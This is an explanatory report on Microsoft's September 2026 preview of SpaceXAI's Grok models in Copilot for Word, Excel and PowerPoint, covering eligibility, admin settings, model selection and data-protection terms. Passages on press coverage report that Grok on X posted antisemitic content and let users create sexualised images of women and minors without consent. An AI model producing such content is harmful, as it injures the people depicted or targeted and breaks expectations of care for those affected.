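# Grok in Microsoft 365 Copilot: the September 2026 rollout in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

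## What are Microsoft 365 Copilot and Grok?

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations for use in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and its other work applications. Grok is a family of AI models from SpaceXAI, a company that Elon Musk founded as xAI in 2023 and renamed in July 2026. The chatbot on Musk's social network, X, is also called Grok. In September 2026, Microsoft began offering Grok as one of the models behind Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, alongside models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

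### The model and the product around it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one token at a time. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing and computer code, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token. To answer a question, the model starts with the question's text and adds tokens until the answer is complete. The first phase of training produces a base model, which developers often reuse across several releases (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). A later phase, reinforcement learning, improves the base model's reasoning by giving it tasks and strengthening whatever led to good results.

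A model cannot open a spreadsheet or change a slide on its own, so Copilot sends it the relevant text and acts on its reply. Because Copilot and the model exchange mostly text, Microsoft can replace one model with another without changing the interface. In September 2025, it added Anthropic's models to Copilot while keeping OpenAI's (Microsoft, 2025). Users of Researcher, a Copilot tool for longer research tasks, could then try Claude.

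The models available in Copilot have different strengths. Microsoft tells administrators in its technical documentation that the choice of model can affect performance, response quality and cost. It also says that it runs some models on its Azure cloud, while outside companies run others, some of them as "subprocessors" that handle data on Microsoft's behalf. Users can choose a model from a menu called the model picker or let Copilot choose through automatic model selection.

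### A request from start to finish

An analyst with a regional sales workbook open in Excel might type a request in the Copilot pane to add a column showing growth over last year, then chart the five weakest regions.

The instruction contains no sales figures, so Copilot has to add context before a model can do anything useful with it. The obvious source is the open workbook. Copilot can also draw on the analyst's other work through a layer Microsoft calls Work IQ, which covers files, meetings, chats and working relationships, according to Microsoft's *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents*. If a planning document contains the firm's own definition of "growth", the model might receive it this way. The organisation's existing permissions and sensitivity labels still apply, and Copilot does not process protected content where the settings block extraction.

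Copilot adds a system prompt to the instruction and the context. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions written by the product's maker. It typically sets the tone and format of answers, tells the model what to refuse and lists the actions it may request. This is a large part of why the same model can behave differently in two products. Windows Central, in *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel*, told readers not to expect the irreverent style of Grok on X inside Copilot, because Grok works there under Microsoft's system prompts and safeguards. That is a reasonable expectation about tone, but a system prompt steers a model without retraining it, so some habits from training may still appear.

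The model then produces its answer, which could be a single sentence in the pane if the analyst had asked only which region did worst. For an edit, the answer has to specify changes that Excel can carry out, such as where to add a column, which formula to fill it with and which cells a chart should use. Copilot then makes those changes in the workbook. In a longer job the cycle repeats, and the result of one change goes back to the model as context for the next. Software that works through a task in this way is called an "agent", and Microsoft describes such features as "agentic".

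Finally, the analyst can review the changes and undo them. Because Copilot writes real formulas into the sheet, someone can click on a wrong growth rate and check how it was calculated, which wouldn't be possible if the number were only in a sentence.

Deutscher gives SpaceXAI's list price for Grok 4.7, its newest model, as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 20,000 tokens of context (about 15,000 words) and a 1,000-token answer would cost 4.6 cents, including 4 cents for the context. An agentic job that made ten such requests would cost about 46 cents. Copilot customers do not pay these rates directly, because Microsoft charges them for a licence per user, and Microsoft's own terms with a supplier may differ from the list price. But a model's price matters to a company that runs millions of such requests.

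### What Copilot could do by mid-2026

Early versions of Copilot could discuss a document but were poor at changing it. Sumit Chauhan, who leads product and engineering for the Office applications, wrote in a Microsoft post on 22 April 2026 that the models of the time "were not powerful enough" to operate Word or Excel, which left Copilot "a passive partner". Better models made Copilot a more capable editor over the following years. Microsoft called the new editing ability "Agent Mode" during the preview, then dropped the name, saying it was no longer a separate mode. Word and Excel had the feature first. With the April post, it became generally available in PowerPoint too, and multi-step editing became the default in all three applications.

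In Word, Copilot could by then draft a document from scratch, restructure an existing one or rewrite it for a different audience. In Excel, it could build and explain an analysis, adding formulas, tables and charts to the workbook. In PowerPoint, it could update an old deck with new figures while keeping to the company's template. Microsoft had also introduced Copilot Cowork, built with Anthropic's technology, for jobs that run for minutes or hours across several files and applications.

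With the April release, Microsoft reported that weekly Copilot tries per user had risen over the previous month by 67% in Excel, 52% in Word and 11% in PowerPoint. The rate of thumbs-up ratings had risen by 65%, 21% and 25% respectively. These are relative increases, and without the starting levels a reader cannot tell whether satisfaction in Excel went from poor to middling or from good to excellent. The ratings also measure whether users liked the result, not whether it was correct. Microsoft's next steps included making Copilot more reliable at editing complex, high-stakes work such as finance spreadsheets and legal documents.

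Microsoft has kept changing how the applications are arranged. *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft put the three programs inside the Copilot app in November 2026.

### The Frontier program

Microsoft often releases new Copilot features first through the Frontier program, which is for customers who have signed up to try unfinished work. Copilot Cowork moved from a small research preview into the program in March 2026. Claude also came to Copilot's main chat through the program, and Grok followed in September. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint* (Shintaku, 2026), both organisations and individual users can enrol, and anyone outside the program will not see the Grok models. Grok users need the normal Microsoft 365 Copilot licence as well as enrolment.

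Microsoft uses the name "Frontier" for more than one thing. The Frontier program is a way to get features early. The Frontier Suite, also called Microsoft 365 E7, is a paid bundle that includes Copilot along with security and management tools. It went on sale in May 2026 at $99 per user per month.

### Products that share the name

Microsoft uses the name "Copilot" for several products, and news that Grok has come "to Copilot" or "to Microsoft" can refer to more than one of them. The last entry in the table is not a Copilot product, but reports often mention it alongside the others.

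| Product | Who uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Employees of organisations that pay for it | Helps with documents, email, meetings and other work, using the organisation's data |
| Consumer Copilot | Individuals | Answers questions and chats, on the web, on phones and in Windows |
| GitHub Copilot | Programmers | Writes and edits code; GitHub is Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code |
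| Copilot Studio | IT staff and business teams | Builds an organisation's own AI agents, for example for procurement or for introducing new employees |
| Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry | Software developers | Offers a catalogue of models from many companies, for use in the developers' own applications |

The first two products overlap more than the table suggests. Microsoft also gave the April 2026 editing features to subscribers of Microsoft 365 Premium, Personal and Family, its plans for individuals and households. A family may therefore have an assistant in Word much like the one at the office, but without an employer's administrator deciding which companies' models may work on its files.

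Microsoft offered Grok through its Azure cloud well before adding it to Word. Axios reported in *Microsoft will host Elon Musk's Grok in its cloud* (2025) that Grok joined the Azure catalogue in May 2025, when Microsoft said that it and its partners hosted 1,900 models. The catalogue is now called Microsoft Foundry. Developers who choose Grok there get the model and have to build the product around it themselves.

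Microsoft next added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio, presenting it in *More choice, more flexibility* as an option for fast reasoning. This use of Grok is the one most easily confused with the September 2026 offer. Shintaku, whose blog covers Microsoft's business with public bodies in California, warned readers about an older Microsoft help page on connecting to SpaceXAI's models. The page was for people building agents in Copilot Studio, which had different terms for customers' data.

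### Grok and its versions

Musk's company released Grok in November 2023 as a chatbot for paying users of X. About a year later, it gave free users limited access. The company has since released separate Grok apps and put Grok in Tesla cars. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to "grok" something means to understand it completely. Musk has long promoted Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he considers politically correct, and on X it has a reputation for wit and provocation.

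Grok also has a worse reputation. Bloomberg judged in *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) that headlines about antisemitic responses and sexualised images had overshadowed Grok's technical advances. The Grok chatbot, which has its own system prompt, image tools and audience on X, is separate from the language model of the same name. Microsoft has built the language model into its own product, Copilot.

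Grok 3 appeared in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and Grok 4.1 in November. The 2026 releases turned towards paid work. Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), described Grok 4.5, released in July, as a tool for coding and agentic tasks more than a consumer chatbot. The company trained it with Cursor, an AI coding software maker it had just acquired. *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported the next version on 12 August. Grok 4.6 was the company's flagship when Microsoft announced its offer a month later.

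Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September and was still the newest version in early December 2026. According to Deutscher, it has a new base model and was trained with reinforcement learning on harder tasks, with more time to work on them. The company also designed it to work with Grok Bot, software that splits a large job among several agents that can check one another's output. Because new versions come out so quickly, a test of "Grok" from spring 2026 covers a model several versions old, and any judgement of its quality needs a version number.

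### From xAI to SpaceXAI

xAI acquired X in 2025. On 2 February 2026, Musk announced that xAI would merge with SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company. Bloomberg reported that the deal valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion. China Daily (2026) reported that Musk said on 6 May that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that its products would become "SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX". SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. The new name and logo became official on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), although company filings did not yet reflect the change.

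In early October, Musk said that SpaceXAI would be renamed SpaceXSI, following President Trump's call to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Musk gave no date for the change, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, but the company has since adopted the name.

Sources use different names for Grok's developer. Windows Central called it xAI on 14 September 2026, two months after the name changed to SpaceXAI, and a week later Deutscher credited Grok 4.7 to SpaceX. All three names refer to the same developer, and the models belong to the same family.

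## What did Microsoft announce in September 2026, and what has happened since?

On 12 September 2026, Microsoft announced that it was adding Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The announcement, "Expanding model choice in Copilot with Grok", appeared on Tech Community, Microsoft's site for customers and IT professionals. Microsoft offered Grok as a preview and tightly limited who could use it. As of early December, there was no record that Microsoft had relaxed those limits.

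### The terms of the preview

Microsoft opened the preview only to customers in the Frontier program. The same day, Quintet (2026) reported in *Microsoft Adds Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint* that these customers get Grok only if an administrator turns on a separate setting, which is off by default. Shintaku compared this setting to the switch that controls Claude.

Claude now has an easier route to users than Grok, which someone at each organisation has to choose to turn on. Claude is already on in most commercial Copilot tenants, according to *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026), a post on buckleyPLANET by the technology blogger Christian Buckley. Microsoft's *AI Subprocessors overview* advises administrators to check their settings because some outside AI providers are on by default.

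Microsoft also excluded 32 countries from the preview: the European Union members, the United Kingdom and the four states of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Microsoft's wording, quoted by Quickenden (2026) in *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot*, limits the exclusion to "during the preview" but contains no commitment to offer Grok in Europe afterwards. Quickenden, who writes from the UK, took it to mean that British and European customers would have to wait "a little longer".

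Quickenden wrote on 17 September that Microsoft was releasing Grok in phases, starting in the United States, so eligible customers elsewhere might also have had to wait.

Under these terms, a financial analyst in Chicago could use Grok in Excel if she had a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, she or her employer had joined the Frontier program, and her administrator had turned the setting on. She could not use it in Copilot's general chat, which Shintaku listed among the uses Microsoft had not yet evaluated. An analyst at a company in Munich could not use Grok in Copilot at all, even with the same licence and Frontier enrolment.

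Microsoft is running the preview mainly to gather feedback and learn how customers use Grok in ordinary office work, according to The News International's *Microsoft adds grok models to Copilot across Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026). Microsoft says it puts models through testing, safety validation and "Responsible AI" reviews before customers get them.

Wider access depends on customer feedback, usage and how well Grok fits the product, but reports differ on how certain that expansion is. Quintet wrote that Microsoft would weigh these factors before deciding whether to bring Grok to more of Copilot. Shintaku described an "intent" to extend it to other uses, and Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* told readers to expect general support in the future. Quintet's reading fits the criteria best, since Microsoft would have little reason to evaluate usage and fit if it had already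 decided. None of these reports gives a target or a date.

Microsoft presented the move as part of its multi-model strategy, which it said gives customers a choice of leading models while "maintaining the trusted Copilot experience". Windows Central said that having more suppliers also gives Copilot a fallback when one of them has an outage. During the preview, that could help only tenants that have turned Grok on. An extra model also cannot protect customers from failures in Microsoft's own services, such as the November 2026 outage that, according to Constantin, took down Outlook and Teams worldwide.

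### Which version of Grok?

Microsoft does not appear to have said which version of Grok it was offering. Reports on the announcement refer only to "Grok models", and the menu's four choices (Auto, GPT, Claude and Grok) have no version numbers. By contrast, Microsoft named Grok 4.1 Fast in the title of its February 2026 Copilot Studio announcement.

Grok 4.6 is the most obvious candidate because it was the flagship at the time. Musk had postponed the release of Grok 4.7 on 11 September, the day before the announcement. In a post quoted by Quintet, he wrote that the model "still gives up on hard tasks" too early and was not yet rigorous enough in checking its work.

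Microsoft could also have chosen a cheaper model, as it did for Copilot Studio. According to Buckley, Grok 4.1 Fast cost $0.20 per million input tokens in Microsoft Foundry, while Grok 4.6 started at $2. Copilot sends a lot of context with each request, so the choice of version could greatly affect Microsoft's costs, and perhaps the quality of the answers.

A menu entry without a version number also lets Microsoft easily replace the model without users noticing. A company that compared Grok with Claude in September and again in December might have tested a different version of one or both. Anyone running such a trial should record the date and ask Microsoft which versions were in use.

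### What Nadella and Musk said

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promoted the news on X as "More model choice" and welcomed Grok to Copilot. Musk responded on 12 September with "Grok available in Microsoft Copilot" (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk welcomes Grok integration into Microsoft Copilot*). He then added that Grok would make his own spreadsheets and slides "10 times better".

Mullick mentions no test or measurement behind that figure, and it is best read as promotion. Musk's first post was accurate but left out the conditions. A Copilot customer who read it and opened Word that afternoon would probably not have found Grok there.

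Mullick also wrote that the integration put Grok inside applications that businesses, students and professionals use every day. That is true of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but the preview is available to only a small share of their users. Most of Europe was excluded from the start, including organisations that pay for Copilot.

### How the press covered it

The first reports drew heavily on Microsoft's announcement but differed in their coverage of Grok itself. The Spanish news agency EFE emphasised the scandal over sexual images. The same day, the Dominican newspaper El Día published the agency's story, *Microsoft integra la IA Grok de Elon Musk en Copilot* (2026), whose full headline adds, in translation, "despite its controversy over nonconsensual images". The second paragraph explained that the controversy arose because Grok had let users create and alter images to undress or sexualise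 women and minors without their consent. The details of the rollout followed.

Quintet, The News International, Mullick and Windows Central reported the news without mentioning the scandal. They described the new menu option and, in most cases, the restrictions on it, but not why an employer might hesitate to turn it on. EFE gave its readers that context at once. The scandal concerned Grok's image tools, however, and Microsoft was offering Grok for work on documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

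Some headlines in Europe mentioned the exclusion. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico ran *Grok arriva in Word, Excel e PowerPoint, ma l'Europa resta fuori* ("Grok arrives in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but Europe stays out"), and Quickenden's title included "but not for EU and UK yet".

Some of the specialist press focused on Grok's personality. Windows Central warned readers in its headline not to "expect snark in your spreadsheets". Anderson (2026) was more sceptical in *Microsoft Copilot Brings Grok Into the Fold*, whose headline adds that "the Fit Still Feels Off". Anderson wrote that Microsoft had been careful to stress that Grok would not behave in Copilot as it does on X. Tone is a fair concern for anyone drafting a letter to a client, but a much smaller one than the concern EFE raised.

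Two months later, in his comparison of Grok and Claude, Buckley praised Grok's price and rapid improvement but wrote that it carried more "trust baggage" than any other leading model he could think of. He covered both the sexual images and the antisemitic posts that Grok had published on X in July 2025. His main point for companies was that Grok's arrival in Office had turned an argument among fans on X into a decision for IT departments. He also disclosed that he had asked both Claude and Grok Bot to review his draft.

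### The position in early December 2026

There is no record that Grok has left preview, reached other parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot or become available in the excluded countries. The latest dated evidence is Buckley's post, published on 13 November and updated the next day. He described a rollout in Word, Excel and PowerPoint that had started with Frontier customers, and said a user "in the right tenant" could now find Grok in the menu.

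This evidence is indirect, because Buckley was comparing two models, not investigating the preview's status. But he was writing for the people who decide whether to enable Grok, and a general release would have been important news for them. Grok was therefore probably still in preview in mid-November. The only evidence that it stayed in preview for the next three weeks is that no change was reported.

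Microsoft had a good opportunity to announce one at Ignite, its annual conference for IT professionals and developers, which opened in San Francisco on 17 November. Constantin reported that Nadella called Copilot "the new operating system for work" in his keynote. He introduced Copilot Workspaces, where teams can work together with Copilot and their agents. Frontier customers also began to receive Code, which builds working apps from plain-language instructions, and Autopilot, an agent that keeps working in the background.

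Microsoft's own models got the attention at Ignite. Microsoft AI announced them in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), and Constantin described the group as the other big launch of the day, led by a model called MAI Code 2. There is no record of an announcement about Grok in Copilot at the event.

Since Ignite, Microsoft has offered Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the Copilot app as well as separately. It is unclear whether the existing terms let customers in the preview choose Grok in both places. Even if they do, that would not extend Grok to Copilot's general chat.

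Buckley noted that Grok is also available in GitHub Copilot, Copilot Studio and Microsoft Foundry, but those offerings are separate from the preview in Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

Administrators may see Grok's supplier called either SpaceXSI, its new name, or SpaceXAI. The company's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 12 October, use the new name but identify the legal entity as SpaceXAI LLC. These terms cover individuals who use Grok directly, not Copilot customers.

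Grok has gone twelve weeks without an expansion, but that is not necessarily a bad sign, because Anthropic's models also took months to gain a wider role. Microsoft announced their arrival in September 2025 under a very similar title, "Expanding model choice in Microsoft 365 Copilot". Copilot Cowork, which uses Anthropic's models, reached the Frontier program about six months later, and users can now also choose Claude for editing in Excel. If Microsoft follows a similar timetable with Grok, a wider role might not come until spring 2027. There are no public figures on how many customers have turned Grok on or how often they use it, so outsiders cannot yet judge it against Microsoft's own criteria.

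## How does a request in Word, Excel or PowerPoint reach Grok?

A request reaches Grok only if the user meets the preview's requirements for licence, Frontier access and region, and the administrator's setting allows it. The administrator can also limit Grok to named people. The user must then choose Grok in the model picker or, perhaps, leave the choice to Copilot. Microsoft's earlier document-creating agents, which ran on Anthropic's models, similarly required a licence, Frontier access and an administrator's consent.

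### Licence, enrolment and region

The employer buys the licences, and an administrator assigns them to named people. Employees without a licence are not offered a choice of models. According to the technology site Gadget Hacks, enterprise staff without the paid add-on have to use the separate Copilot app, while people at smaller firms may get a basic chat instead of the full assistant inside Word or Excel. An employee who can't find the Copilot button may still have a licence. Microsoft explained in July 2026 that it had moved the button when it gave the Office applications a single way to open Copilot.

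Enrolment in the Frontier program is usually the employer's decision too. According to Microsoft's setup guide, setup requires an account with an administrator role for AI, security or the Office apps. Employees who enrol on their own still depend on their administrator for the provider setting. People outside the program see the usual menu without Grok.

Enrolment may also differ between the desktop, web and mobile versions of Office. In a 2025 notice, Microsoft told administrators to put desktop users on the beta version and to enrol web and mobile users through a setting in the admin centre. If this still applies, an employee could have a preview feature in Excel on the web but not in the desktop program.

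Microsoft alone decides which regions are eligible. Quickenden quoted wording that excludes "Frontier customers in" the EU, the EFTA states and the UK. The customer is normally the organisation, so an employee of a London firm would probably not gain access by travelling to New York. Microsoft does not appear to have explained how it treats the European staff of an American tenant. Quickenden expected companies with tenants in several regions to see SpaceXAI appear as a provider.

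### The administrator's controls

The provider setting is in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website where administrators manage a tenant. Microsoft's *Anthropic models available when editing Word documents* (2026) gives the path as Copilot > Settings > "View all" > "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors". The administrator selects a provider there and enables or disables it. Shintaku described the Grok setting as the same type of switch, so SpaceXAI should appear on that page.

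Microsoft's guide to Anthropic's models places the page under "Data access" in one passage and "User access" in another, so looking for the setting by name is more reliable than following the menu path. The guide also says that only a global administrator, the role with the widest powers, can make the decision. That may be out of date, since Tobias Asböck, a systems engineer, wrote in Topedia's *Granular access control for third-party AI model providers in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that AI Administrators can now assign access to providers.

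Some American companies may have an older xAI setting from when Microsoft offered Grok to agent builders in Copilot Studio under different terms. Turning on that setting was probably not enough to enable Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Quintet reported a separate setting for the new offer. Microsoft also required customers to opt in again when Anthropic's status changed, in regions where Claude was off by default.

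An administrator does not have to choose between everyone and no one. The Australian firm Fenwick (2026) listed a third option, specific users and groups. Microsoft introduced it in late April 2026, and Microsoft's *Admins will be able to enable third‑party model providers* (2026) sets out the limits:

- An administrator can add up to 999 users and groups in any combination, including groups inside other groups.
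- The choice covers a provider, not a model. A company cannot approve one version of Grok and block the next.
- The same list applies in Copilot Studio.

A bank could therefore try Grok with ten analysts. The rest of its staff would not see Grok in the menu.

The new setting may take several hours to reach the chosen users, as Asböck found with earlier changes. He warned readers not to rely on the 15 minutes shown on the screen. Microsoft also releases Copilot features to some of a tenant's users before the others. If it does the same with the preview, two colleagues with identical permissions could see different menus for a while.

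Turning off a model provider can also disable Copilot features that depend on it. Copilot Cowork, for example, works only in tenants that have Anthropic turned on. No Copilot feature is known to depend on Grok in this way, so an organisation that leaves SpaceXAI off loses only the option of using its models.

### The model picker

The user makes the final choice of model. In PowerPoint, the model picker is a drop-down menu in the top-right corner of the Copilot pane and is set to Auto by default, according to Microsoft's *Choose your AI model when editing presentations in PowerPoint* (2026). Quintet's screenshot of the Grok preview shows the four choices under the heading "General use". People who never open the menu stay on Auto, so they may not notice that their administrator has enabled Grok.

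The menu entry for GPT-5.6, like the one for Grok, leaves the exact model unclear. GPT-5.6 arrived in July in three variants of different size and cost, but the menus in Excel and PowerPoint offered only "GPT-5.6". Office Watch, an independent site about Microsoft Office, complained that paying customers could not tell which variant they were getting. Microsoft gave even less detail in Copilot's general chat, where Menard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed*, found "Quick response" and "Think deeper" in place of the GPT models.

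Heavy users may also reach usage limits. According to Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026), Microsoft limits use of the premium models but expects few people to notice. Copilot warns users who are close to the limit, and they can switch to Auto or another model. Microsoft does not appear to have said whether Grok counts as a premium model.

### Automatic model selection

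On 22 September 2026, ten days after the Grok announcement, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to Auto's choice of models. The update covered Word, Excel, PowerPoint, general chat, Cowork and Copilot Studio. It mainly gave users and Copilot stronger models to choose from, since Claude had been in Copilot for a year and PowerPoint had offered Auto since the spring. Quickenden (2026), in *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*, overstates the change by calling it a shift to a "multi-model architecture" and one of the most significant updates since Copilot's launch.

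The models available in Copilot keep changing. Microsoft's public Copilot roadmap shows Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra arriving in early September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Its list of announcements does not include Grok, although it includes other features that began in the Frontier program. Quickenden's account of the September update does not mention it either.

Microsoft has not published the rules that Auto follows, but it has preferences among suppliers. In July it made GPT-5.6 the preferred model across the Office applications, as IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* reported, two months after making Claude the default in several of them. If Auto follows these preferences, Microsoft can move a lot of work from one supplier to another without users changing anything.

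Whether Auto can send work to Grok is not documented. Windows Central wrote that once an administrator has enabled the integration, users can let Copilot pick the best model or choose GPT, Claude or Grok themselves. That leaves open whether the automatic choice includes all three. Microsoft's general description of AI subprocessors would allow Auto to use Grok, since an enabled provider's models "might be used" in supported Copilot apps.

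GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, is a reason to doubt that Auto uses Grok. It offers Grok in its menu, but its automatic system, Copilot Fusion, chooses among Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026). Office Copilot may work the same way, but an administrator cannot count on that. It is safer to assume that Auto may use Grok for anyone who has access to it, and to leave SpaceXAI off for people whose work must not be sent there.

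Microsoft has not documented whether Copilot labels answers from Grok, though in its guide to Anthropic's models it promises on-screen indicators when Claude is in use. Office Watch considered Auto acceptable for simple prompts but worrying for complex work, where it thought users should know which model they are using. It suggested that Microsoft could save money by using its own models under Auto without telling customers, but gave no evidence that Microsoft does so.

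Sometimes more than one model contributes to an answer. Researcher, for example, can write a report with one model and improve it with a second. Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026) put the extra cost of one such method, Critique, at about 20%, and the total cost of another, Council, at about two and a half times that of a single model. Microsoft does not pass that cost on directly to subscribers. There is no sign that Microsoft uses Grok in either method, but a label naming only one model would not fully describe work done this way.

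Anyone who needs to know that Grok handled a task should select it by hand.

### What Microsoft puts around the model

In Copilot, Grok runs with Microsoft's system prompt and the organisation's own material from Work IQ. Copilot also gives it the application's own editing actions, which Technology Record's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities now generally available across Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint* calls "app-native actions".

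Separate programs called filters can also check a request before it reaches the model, or a reply before it reaches the user, and block what they recognise as harmful. A filter can catch a reply that breaks the system prompt's rules because it does not rely on the model to follow instructions. It can also miss harmful text or block harmless text. Microsoft does not appear to have published which filters it applies to Grok in Copilot or how strict they are.

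Christian Buckley noted on buckleyPLANET that the Grok chatbot on X also has direct access to live posts there, which makes it good at following breaking news but exposes it to rumour, satire and spam. Reports of Microsoft's announcement do not mention such access in Copilot, so a marketing manager who picks Grok in Word to find out what people are posting about a rival may not get live posts.

Grok posted antisemitic content in July 2025 after an update meant to make it less "politically correct". According to Buckley, xAI blamed a flawed code update, deleted posts, temporarily disabled the chatbot and revised its system prompts. Microsoft writes its own instructions for Copilot, so changes to Grok's prompt on X should not affect Grok in Word, but changes SpaceXAI makes to the model itself could if Microsoft adopts the new version.

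Microsoft's system prompt and filters keep Grok's tone professional in Copilot, and they would do so under any contract. Windows Central credited the tone to subprocessor status, writing that subprocessors "sit under Microsoft's system prompts and enterprise guardrails". But that status is contractual and governs how an outside company may handle customers' data. Microsoft also gives it to firms that supply contract staff, where no system prompt is involved.

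For example, Copilot ran OpenAI's models for years under Microsoft's instructions, on Microsoft's own cloud, before OpenAI became a subprocessor. OpenAI took on that role for some Copilot services in June 2026, as the analyst David Berry reported in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* (2026).

### One request in three tenants

Suppose an analyst has an Excel workbook with 400 invoices on one sheet and 392 bank payments on another. She asks Copilot to reconcile the two and list whatever does not match.

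**In a US tenant with Grok enabled**, the analyst has a licence and Frontier access, and her administrator has put her in the group that may use SpaceXAI's models. She chooses Grok in the picker. Copilot sends it her request with the relevant parts of both sheets, Microsoft's instructions and the list of available actions. Grok might return an instruction to add a sheet with a formula that looks up each invoice number among the payments.

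Copilot adds the sheet and returns the results to Grok. If far too many invoices have no match, Grok may detect that one sheet stores the numbers with leading zeros and request a column that removes them. On the second attempt, 389 pairs match, leaving 11 invoices without a payment and 3 payments without an invoice. If she had stayed on Auto, Copilot would have taken similar steps, but she might not have known which company's model had processed her figures.

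In a US tenant outside Frontier, the analyst's menu offers Auto, GPT and, unless her administrator has disabled Anthropic, Claude. Copilot sends the same sheets to one of those models, along with Copilot's instructions and editing tools. She still gets a reconciliation, which may be better or worse than Grok's. Her administrator cannot give her Grok through the provider setting alone, because she or her employer would first have to join Frontier.

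If the analyst's employer is a UK tenant that has paid for Copilot and joined Frontier, she has no Grok in her menu, and her administrator can't add it during the preview. Under the defaults Microsoft described in April 2026, she wouldn't have Claude either until an administrator turned it on, so her request would probably go to GPT. She could paste both sheets into Grok's own app, but that would take her employer's figures outside Copilot and the employer's contract with Microsoft.

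## Who is responsible for the data that Grok processes?

When Copilot in Word, Excel or PowerPoint sends a customer's data to Grok, Microsoft is responsible to that customer for how SpaceXAI handles it. SpaceXAI is Microsoft's subprocessor, so the customer's contract with Microsoft covers the data and the customer signs nothing with SpaceXAI. When Microsoft offered Grok to people building agents seven months earlier, its terms left customers to deal with SpaceXAI on their own.

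The customer keeps some responsibility in either case. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller", and Microsoft is its "processor". PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, pointed out that regulators can hold the controller accountable even when a supplier that Microsoft brought in made the mistake. An American company that tries Grok may have the same duties if its files contain data about people in Europe.

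### Three arrangements for AI models

Microsoft tells customers that "data does not leave Microsoft" when they use models it runs itself on Azure. Its Data Protection Addendum (DPA), the part of the customer contract that governs how it processes personal and customer data, applies in full to these models. Customers deal with Microsoft on auditing and data location, as they do for email or stored files. Most of OpenAI's models in Copilot have worked this way.

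If an outside company runs the model as a subprocessor, the data may go to that company's servers, but Microsoft's DPA still applies there. Microsoft has explained this arrangement most fully for Anthropic, which became a subprocessor in January 2026. It supervises Anthropic through contractual and technical safeguards. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims over AI output, covers Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot. However, Microsoft excluded Claude from its promises to process data within Europe or within a customer's own country.

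An independent processor deals with the customer directly, under its own contract. Anthropic had this role in Copilot in late 2025, and Microsoft warned administrators that the data would go outside Microsoft's systems and audit controls. Customers also lost Microsoft's commitments on data location, service levels and copyright, and had to rely on Anthropic's commercial terms instead.

The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If a law firm uses Copilot to edit a merger agreement and the model's supplier leaks the draft, a firm covered by the DPA can go to Microsoft, which must report security incidents within 72 hours. A firm that used an independent processor has to consult the supplier's contract. SpaceXSI, for example, has its own data processing addendum, with a separate definition of a security incident, and can engage subprocessors.

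### Grok under each arrangement

Microsoft has offered Grok under all three arrangements, beginning with hosting. Grok 3 joined the Azure catalogue in May 2025 with Microsoft's usual service level agreements, according to Warren's *Microsoft is now hosting xAI’s Grok 3 models*. Developers could build with Grok while keeping their data on Microsoft's cloud.

Copilot Studio offered much less protection, under an arrangement Shintaku summed up as "use at your own risk". In February 2026, Microsoft told Copilot Studio customers that Grok 4.1 Fast ran outside Microsoft's systems and that their relationship with xAI would be "independent of Microsoft". Each organisation had to opt in, and the people building agents had to accept xAI's terms. Microsoft also advised against using such outside models in production because they might slow down or time out.

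The September offer brought Grok in Office under Microsoft's contract. The table compares the terms. "Not announced" means Microsoft did not address the point when it launched the preview.

| | Azure catalogue, May 2025 | Copilot Studio, February 2026 | Copilot in Office, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Hosted by Microsoft | Independent processor | Subprocessor |
| Where Grok runs | Microsoft's cloud | Outside Microsoft's systems | Not announced |
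| Whose data terms apply | Microsoft's | SpaceXAI's | Microsoft's |
| Audit | Microsoft's controls | Outside Microsoft's controls | Microsoft supervises SpaceXAI |
| Data-location promises | Microsoft's terms | None from Microsoft | Not announced |
| Copyright protection | Not confirmed for Grok | None from Microsoft | Likely, as for Claude |
| Storage by SpaceXAI | None, if data stays with Microsoft | None, according to Microsoft | Not announced |
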